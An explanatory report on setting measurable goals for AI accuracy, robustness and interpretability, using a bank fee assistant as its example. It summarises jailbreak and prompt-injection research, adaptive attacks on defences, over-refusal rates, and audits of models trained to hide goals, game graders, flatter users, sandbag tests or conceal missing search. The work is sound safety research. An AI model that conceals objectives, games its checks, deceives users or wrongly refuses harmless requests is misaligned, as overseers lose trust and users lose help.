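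The table compares four leading results from Artificial Analysis over the year with one from Anthropic. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that without web search the model got 60.1% of a set of difficult questions right and was unsure on 12.9%. The other shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the scores that Artificial Analysis publishes. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

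| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Net score | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 33 | −21 |

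The two models at the top are a real example of systems A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers and has the better net score. The last column is only a rough indication, because the models were not told about the penalty of 3 and might have abstained more if they had been. Results from different versions of the test are not comparable. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

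A goal for "hallucination rate" needs a specified denominator. Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions, which is about 24% of the questions it answered and 69% of those it did not get right. Artificial Analysis uses the last definition, under which a system that answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Readers also need the model's accuracy to tell whether it abstained wisely or on nearly everything.

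Models that abstain too often are less useful. *PhantomBench* finds that the models best at declining questions about imaginary things also tend to decline more questions about real things. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

The unit of counting can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package mention (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts and each refusal counts as a response without an invented package. Longer answers also make per-claim and per-response error rates differ. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses contained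 a major error.

OpenAI's newer results are harder to compare. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in normal use. OpenAI measured whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. A model could improve on both measures by abstaining more often, so these results need an abstention rate beside them.

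### Errors in the answer key

If 5 of the 100 answers in an answer key are wrong, a perfect system will normally score 95. A system that scores 97 must have matched at least two of the wrong answers, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Penalties for wrong answers make the problem worse. At *t* = 0.75, the perfect system not only misses the point for each of the five faulty questions but also loses 3 more, so it scores 95 − 15 = 80. At *t* = 0.9, it scores 50.

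Errors in the answer key also matter more as systems improve. If 50 answers in a 1,000-question test are faulty, a system that scores 60% has 400 misses, and the faulty answers account for at most an eighth of them. For a system that scores 94%, they could account for 50 of the 60 misses. A difference in score between two strong systems may then have nothing to do with their accuracy.

Coding tests have a version of this problem, because they use a computer environment and a checking program instead of an answer key. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a repaired edition of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. In the older edition, an agent that could do a task might have failed it because of a gap in the test setup. The repairs to the instructions and environments were meant to make scores reflect the agents' ability.

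In mathematics, the grader can also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks, including Omni-MATH and MATH, use a language model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the one in the key, and that such a grader may occasionally accept a wrong answer. This raises a bad system's score, unlike faulty keys, which usually lower a good system's score, so auditors have to check answers marked right as well as those marked wrong.

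If the bank's answer key had 20 errors among its 2,000 fees, a perfect assistant would score exactly 99%, the target in the earlier example, and one more error would make it fail. Before judging the assistant, the bank should check the key for every question the assistant appears to miss and for a random sample of the others.

### From the test set to the deployed system

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but a deployed assistant may be able to look things up. This usually helps, and Kalai and colleagues count search and other tools among the effective ways to reduce made-up answers. But it also introduces new errors. The bank's assistant may have an up-to-date fee table and still quote a student the business rate, which a recall test would not reveal.

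OpenAI also gave its models tasks that normally require a web search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted how often they did not disclose this in their final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The test omitted the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its own products to discourage such deception, so the rates in those products may be lower.

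Web search can distort a test because the answers may be online. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still solved eight. The effect was small here, but leaked answers can make a score overstate how well a model handles questions that have no answer key online, such as those from a bank's customers.

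A test of separate questions starts the system afresh each time, but in a long conversation a customer may mention a student account in the first message and ask about "the fee" in the tenth. If the assistant gets the account type wrong early on, it may repeat the mistake in every later answer. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier research on this snowballing of errors. A test for the deployed system should therefore draw on real conversations, include the earlier messages, and give the system the same search and tools that customers will have. Otherwise it has weak construct validity as a measure of the answers customers get.

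### A complete accuracy goal

The earlier goal for the bank's assistant required 99% of its answers to agree with the published fees. That rule counts "I don't know" as an error and so rewards guessing. A better version, again with illustrative numbers, might be:

| Part of the goal | The bank's fee assistant |
|---|---|
| System covered | The assistant as customers meet it on 1 June: model, instructions, fee lookup, filters |
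| Property | Accuracy about fees, including abstention when the published fees do not settle the question |
| Measure | 2,000 questions drawn at random from April's customer chats with bank staff, each with the messages before it. Two fee specialists write the key separately and a third settles disagreements. The key gives "I don't know" as the right answer where the published fees do not settle the question. |
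| Threshold | At least 1,700 right and at most 20 wrong; the rest may be unnecessary abstentions |
| Date | 1 June, a month before launch |
| Judge | An outside firm that draws the questions, keeps them secret and grades the answers |
| What follows from a miss | The launch waits, and the firm tests again with new questions |

The threshold has two limits because, in a single penalised score, right answers can offset wrong ones. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, an assistant with 1,700 right and 20 wrong answers scores 1,520. One with 1,900 right and 42 wrong scores 1,522, although it misinforms more than twice as many customers. The penalised score is useful for comparing two versions during development.

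The bank could meet this goal without making the assistant more useful. If business customers ask 10% of the questions, the assistant could decline all 200 of them and still pass. The bank should check abstentions for each customer group and require the assistant to say where the answer can be found when it declines. *KGHaluBench* recommends the same kind of "constructive abstention".

The assistant could also paste the whole fee table into every reply, so that the right fee is always included. OpenAI found that long answers can raise scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, and now deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, the deduction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. The bank could have the firm mark a reply as right only if it states the fee that applies and no others.

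Some failures would remain even then. A customer who asks what a transfer at the counter costs may be told the correct fee but never learn that the same transfer is free in the bank's app.

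## Robustness: performance under attack and under change

The bank's assistant could meet its accuracy goal on 1 June and start failing in July. Customers might begin dictating their questions, so that "transfer fee" arrives as "transfer free", or the bank might introduce a price list with exceptions that the April questions didn't cover. Somebody might also trick the assistant into promising a free transfer, then send the bank a screenshot and demand the money. A robust system handles all of these cases, but a tester needs different measures for changed conditions and for attacks.

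*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. *Non-adversarial* robustness is robustness to changes that nobody intends as an attack, such as blurred images, worn sensors or *distribution shift*, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. *Adversarial* robustness is robustness to deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, so anyone claiming that a system is robust has to state which conditions the claim covers.

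### Measuring robustness to change

To measure robustness to change, the tester takes an ordinary test, alters the inputs by a defined amount, and records how far performance falls. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the tester adds random noise of a stated severity. Suppose the bank's assistant correctly answers 97% of typed questions, 95% of dictated ones, and 80% of those asked in the week after a price change. The average of about 91% hides the drop after the price change, so the bank needs a separate minimum for each condition.

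Such results also go out of date when the customers, the model or the surrounding software change. Qi and colleagues warn that agents trained only on recorded data may behave unpredictably if the real environment differs even slightly from the recorded one. The bank should therefore repeat the test whenever its price list changes.

Average performance within one condition is a reasonable summary of robustness to ordinary change, because that change isn't aimed at the system's weaknesses. An average is less useful for attacks. If the assistant resists 99% of tricks, an attacker will look for the other 1% and needs to find only one that works.

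### What a threat model has to state

The usual measure of adversarial robustness is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. A developer could get this down to 0% by asking an intern to try twice. The rate therefore means nothing without a *threat model*, a statement of who attacks the system and how, which has to include:

- access: whether the attacker can only send messages, or also has a copy of the model, its instructions or its filters
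- attempts: how many the attacker gets, and whether they see the result of each
- time: how many hours or days the attacker can spend
- skill: what the attacker knows and which tools they have
- the forbidden result: what counts as success, and who decides

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. The measured rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model, so a tester can change the rate without changing the model.

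How hard a model is to break depends heavily on the attacker's access to it and on the forbidden result they want. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. On the same model, the institute's experts needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer could honestly report either figure.

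Deciding what counts as forbidden is difficult. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A system that helpfully answered all ten would appear to have serious safety failures.

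The judge's errors can also distort a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. If most of the judge's errors are missed attacks on one system and false alarms on the other, the measured attack success rates can be 46% and 60%. A developer should therefore check the judge's errors separately for each system.

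The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a way to grade cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on what the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores 0 for gain. A development goal could then forbid "any jailbreak with a gain of 2 or more", although the Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

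### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000. If the bank locks an account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. An attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance back to about 63%.

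Published comparisons of attacks have mixed success rates for single attempts with success rates for many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its own attack succeeded if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival got one response per request. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for single answers.

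The formula can overestimate an attacker's success when *p* is an average over many requests. Suppose a tester has 1,000 forbidden requests, of which ten succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average is 0.001, as before. The formula predicts that 1,000 attempts at every request will get answers to 63% of the list, but the attacker gets answers only to those ten requests, or 1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the general pattern. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over requests of unequal difficulty can shrink much more slowly.

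An attacker who will accept any forbidden answer is more likely to succeed than one who wants a specific answer. If they pick a request at random each time, every attempt has the same average chance of success, and the formula holds again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates this case from repeated attempts at one request, and a development goal should too.

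Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from them. An attacker who studies each refusal may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula underestimates the risk. It overestimates the risk if the developer notices the attempts and fixes the weakness, or if the system gives the same reply every time.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by an AI safety startup, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models in a public contest in November 2026. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and everyone had the same chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant made more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model. Some participants probably gave up early, and a skilled minority presumably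 produced most of the 157,308 breaks. The average success rate therefore understates the risk from one determined expert.

### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written without seeing the defence. A developer can train the system to resist those attacks, or choose whichever defence scores best against them. Real attackers see how the system responds and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that adaptive attackers broke 12 recent defences, most of them over 90% of the time. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero.

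Later work found a similar gap for *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Qi and colleagues cite a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The defences that did best against fixed attacks kept the success rates of those attacks low, but attackers who could watch the results and revise their attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

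A model can pass a test by learning the wrong rule. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, the toy could pass by refusing every request with that word. It would then answer a child who asked for bomb instructions without saying "help".

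Running an adaptive attack is not enough to show that a system is robust, because the attack may be weak. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, reports an automated adaptive attack that failed, but the attacking program got no signal about which of its attempts came closer to working. The paper therefore does not count the failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. More developers should limit their claims in this way.

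One remedy suggested by Kaur's calculations is to test whether the attackers can tell a weak system from a strong one. If a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. A fixed list needs about 4,400 harmless responses in a row to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of which kind the system is. A developer can easily check the team's ability by first having it attack a deliberately weakened copy of the system.

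### Proofs for small classifiers, but not for language models

In the late 2010s, researchers proved for some small image classifiers that no change to the pixels of a given image, up to a stated size, would alter the label. Such a *certified bound* is stronger than a test result because it covers every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented, but it does not cover larger changes.

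No one has a comparable guarantee for a large language model. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even checking whether a model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. A "small change" to a sentence is also hard to define, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that AI tests can't support regulation the way crash tests do. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, because physics links the two, but no such theory links one prompt to the next. They therefore want human approval for every high-risk use. Kaur, however, calculates that 299 trials without harm are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. That is right if the trials are roughly independent and resemble real use. Dictated questions can meet this condition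 because the bank can sample them, but Stanovsky and colleagues have the better case on attacks, because attackers pick their own questions.

### Bounties, expert hours and automated attacks

Without proofs, developers have to pay people or programs to attack the system. The main ways of doing this have different weaknesses:

| Yardstick | Cost | Repeatability | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
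| Bug bounties and public contests | Prizes, plus staff to check the claims | Low: different people take part each time | Attacks that finders keep or sell; a quiet bounty may mean that nobody looked |
| Expert hours to first failure | High: scarce specialists for hours or weeks | Moderate at best: depends on the experts and what they learned from earlier models | Everything after the first failure, and attackers with more time |
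| Automated red-teaming | Low per attack, once someone has built the tools | High, if the tools and settings stay the same | Attacks unlike those in the toolkit |

Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes for 8.5 million conversations since September 2024, or roughly 12 cents each. Unlike the organisers of an ordinary bounty, contest organisers also count failed attempts, so they can calculate the attack success rate.

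*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, uses automated attacks to estimate how much an attacker with the group's tools would spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) and 385 of the guided ones (77%) were universal, so testing with random attacks alone would have badly understated the danger.

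A single price per model can also hide changes in where a model is weak. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance in Grok 4.3. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The UK AI Security Institute prefers to measure robustness by how many hours experts need to break a model's safeguards. The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. Davies attributes the gains to effort and investment. Models' general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance,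 so a developer can't count on the next model being more robust just because it is more capable.

The table below gives some of the latest independent results. The prompt-injection figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the expert hours from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Measure | More robust | Less robust |
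|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break in one attempt, chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% | Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% |
| Chance of a break in one attempt, biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra: 2.9% | Gemini 4 Neon: 6.2% |
| Breaks per attempt, November contest | GPT-6.1 Terra: 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 11.4% |
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
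| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 | Grok 4.5: $58 |
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak, cyber | GPT-5.5: 6 hours | (no comparison) |

The figures in these rows can't be converted into one another. The figure for Gemini 4 Argon would be about 0.16% per attack if the 15 attacks were independent, but iAfrica reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which is a reason to doubt independence. FAR.AI's "over $14,000" means that its search found nothing, and FAR.AI warns that this does not certify either model as secure. The six-hour figure is for a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI then updated several times, and the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

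### Wrongly refused requests

The easiest way to make a model resist attacks is to have it refuse more requests, but it then refuses more harmless ones too. *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, measured both effects with 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless version. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14 out of 100 but wrongly refused 22% of the harmless prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66 and refused only 1.4%. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 22 and refused 5.2%, so a developer can sometimes avoid most wrongful refusals with a modest increase in risk.

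As with false alarms from automatic flagging, even a small increase in the rate of wrongful refusals affects many people, because most users are harmless. If the bank gets 100,000 messages a month, a stricter filter might stop five more attacks but raise wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%, which turns away about 1,000 more customers. That would be well worth it if the attacks sought help with nerve gas, but not if they sought false promises about fees.

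The developer has to make this choice again with each new model. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted what the two models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Readers can judge such an adjustment only if the developer publishes how often attacks succeeded and how often the models wrongly refused, both before and after it.

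### A complete robustness goal

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, which gives the bank no number to aim for. A goal that it could meet or miss might be:

| Part of the goal | The bank's fee assistant |
|---|---|
| System covered | The assistant as customers meet it on 1 June: model, instructions, fee lookup, filters |
| Property | Robustness to changed conditions and to attack |
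| Threat model | Attackers use the public chat window and know nothing about the instructions or filters. Ten professional testers get 40 hours and 1,000 messages each, see every reply and may adapt. The forbidden result is a written statement that a customer owes less than the published fee. |
| Measure | Under change: the 2,000 accuracy questions, once dictated, once with typing errors, and once with a revised price list. Under attack: the number of testers who obtain the forbidden result. For wrongful refusals: 1,000 harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a student asking for a waiver. |
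| Threshold | At least 1,600 right and at most 40 wrong in each changed condition; no successful tester; at most 20 wrongful refusals |
| Date | 1 June, a month before launch |
| Judge | An outside firm that hires the testers, keeps the questions secret and has two fee specialists check each claimed success |
| What follows from a miss | The launch waits while the bank repairs the assistant, then new testers try again |

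If the assistant meets the threshold of no successful tester out of ten, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about a quarter of similar testers would succeed. Even if 26% of such testers could break the assistant, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. To lower the limit from a quarter to a tenth, the bank would need 29 testers, all of them unsuccessful, which is probably too expensive for a chatbot that discusses fees.

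The testers should first attack a copy of the assistant without filters. If nobody can break that either, the bank needs better testers before it can learn anything about its assistant. After a repair, the testers should also be free to invent new attacks, because repeating only the ones that worked last time would make this a fixed test.

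## Interpretability: testing whether an explanation is true and useful

Even if the bank's assistant meets its accuracy and robustness goals, nobody can say why it gives its answers or whether it would behave differently in a situation no tester thought of. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, usually by studying its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

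In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal must therefore be weaker, but he did not explain the difference.

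Anthropic later included interpretability in a roadmap goal, which it has since retired. Its researchers have also helped test the field's tools, and some of the results were disappointing.

### What the aim leaves open

Defining *reliably* requires two error rates, one for misses and one for false alarms, because a scan that flagged every model would detect every problem. The aim has to limit both rates, and the limits have to hold for different auditors and for models trained in different ways.

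An aim to *detect* faults needs a comparison with auditing done without interpretability. Interpretability deserves little credit for finding a fault that an auditor could find by chatting with the model for an hour. The aim also has to state whether the auditor must name the fault or only notice that something is wrong.

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so researchers can't tell whether ten discoveries are most of them or a tenth. They get around this with planted-flaw models, which they train to have a known hidden fault.

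The term *problems* needs to be defined with a list graded by severity, as in a good safety benchmark, because Amodei's examples range from power-seeking to a model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses".

Even the date is loose, since "by 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation of a model can be convincing and wrong. Martian, a company that builds interpretability tools, notes that attractive explanations have repeatedly turned out not to depend on the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain.

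A better test is whether the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the model's internals. Amodei gives the example of a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers traced a path from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature and on to "Austin", where a *feature* is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A tester could check this explanation in four steps:

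1. State the claim: the model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas".
2. Predict what follows: without the Texas feature, the model should stop answering "Austin".
3. Switch the feature off and ask the question many times.
4. As a control, switch off an unrelated feature of similar strength and check that the answer stays the same.

Suppose the share of "Austin" answers falls from 95% to 20% without the Texas feature and stays at 94% in the control. The explanation is then mostly *faithful*, meaning it describes what the model really does, but the remaining "Austin" answers suggest the model has another route to the answer. Researchers can also test a feature by amplifying it. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

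An explanation can pass this test and still cover very little. Martian cites a famous analysis of GPT-2 that explains how the model completes one narrow type of sentence, but not how it works out what pronouns refer to in realistic text. Interventions can also push a model into states it never enters in normal use, and the results may seem to confirm a false explanation. A faithfulness target therefore has to specify the range of inputs, the size of the interventions, and the required accuracy of the predictions.

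Testers can also change the prompt instead of the model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a code function's return values as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

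Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, in some runs from the transcript alone and in others also using a tool that reads the target model's activations.

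None of the three tools they tested improved the predictions. This held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings overnight. The tools sometimes revealed useful information, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

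Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which had reason to hope for a better result. Still, the study does not settle how well interpretability works in general, because it used fairly small target models and excluded tools that alter activations. It excluded those tools because a predictor could use them to approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

### Comparing a method with a simple baseline

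A true explanation can still be useless if people can do the job just as well without it. To test usefulness, a tester picks a task with known answers, such as finding the causes of 40 software faults. Half the engineers get the interpretability tool, half get the ordinary logs, and both groups get the same amount of time. The result from the group with the logs is the *baseline*, and the tool's value is how much the other group improves on it. Martian warns against comparing interpretability methods only with one another, since the best of several weak methods can look impressive.

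Tests of an interpretability method must include asking the model as a baseline. Otherwise, a method can seem to read a secret from the model's internals when a plain question would have revealed it. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, addresses this problem by using some models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some trained to explain them falsely, and some trained not to explain them at all. A method gets credit only if it predicts a model's behaviour better than someone limited to prompting the model can.

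The best-known result of this kind concerns *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break activations down into features, which people or another AI model then label. Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. According to Martian, Google DeepMind found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe on a safety-related classification task, and so gave them lower priority.

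A *linear probe* is about the simplest tool for reading activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. For example, suppose an activation has three numbers (real ones have thousands) and the weights are 2, −1 and 0. A prompt that produces the numbers 3, 1 and 5 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 5. If the threshold is 4, the probe flags the prompt as harmful.

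Some critics conclude from results like this that methods which don't make deployed systems easier to control or more robust are, in Martian's summary, "at best scientific curiosities and at worst a distraction".

DeepMind's result counts against sparse autoencoders as a way of reading a model's internals, but in favour of probes, which also read them. A probe needs labelled examples, so a developer can only train it to find a problem that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal a concept that nobody was looking for, and a classification task does not test that ability.

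Potts (2025) offers a more general reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that studying how models work has led to better ones, for instance by improving how they track word order in long texts. But he concedes that he has no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it through further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals had revealed the problem beforehand. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

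Amodei expects that day to come because of deception. He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because you may learn something from the answer, but it is obviously unreliable.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because the field has no agreed standard of measurement. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, reports on a survey of papers at three leading conferences. Most of the papers proposed new methods, and few dealt with definitions, evaluations or applications. In a separate survey, researchers were somewhat optimistic about their tools but had no way to quantify the benefits.

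### Finding planted flaws

Researchers can test whether a method finds flaws that auditors haven't been told about by planting one in a model and having others audit it. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a "red team" trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was graded and to conceal that objective. Four "blue teams" then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

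This was encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The same teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore used AI agents, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered a hidden goal in a challenge previously set for human teams. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing.

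Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, into four models, using a different combination of methods for each. Some of the 56 models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

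With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The effect of tools that read or alter internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on the success rate, on average |
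|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Internal tools can make an agent less successful by distracting it. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, often led the target to admit to faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but did not understand it. Sparse autoencoders showed features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. An evaluation should therefore score the tool and its user together.

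Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation. They revealed features related to AI governance, which raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. A probe cannot make this kind of discovery because it has to be told what to look for. However, the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that use only prompts.

There is some evidence that prompting won't always be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests.

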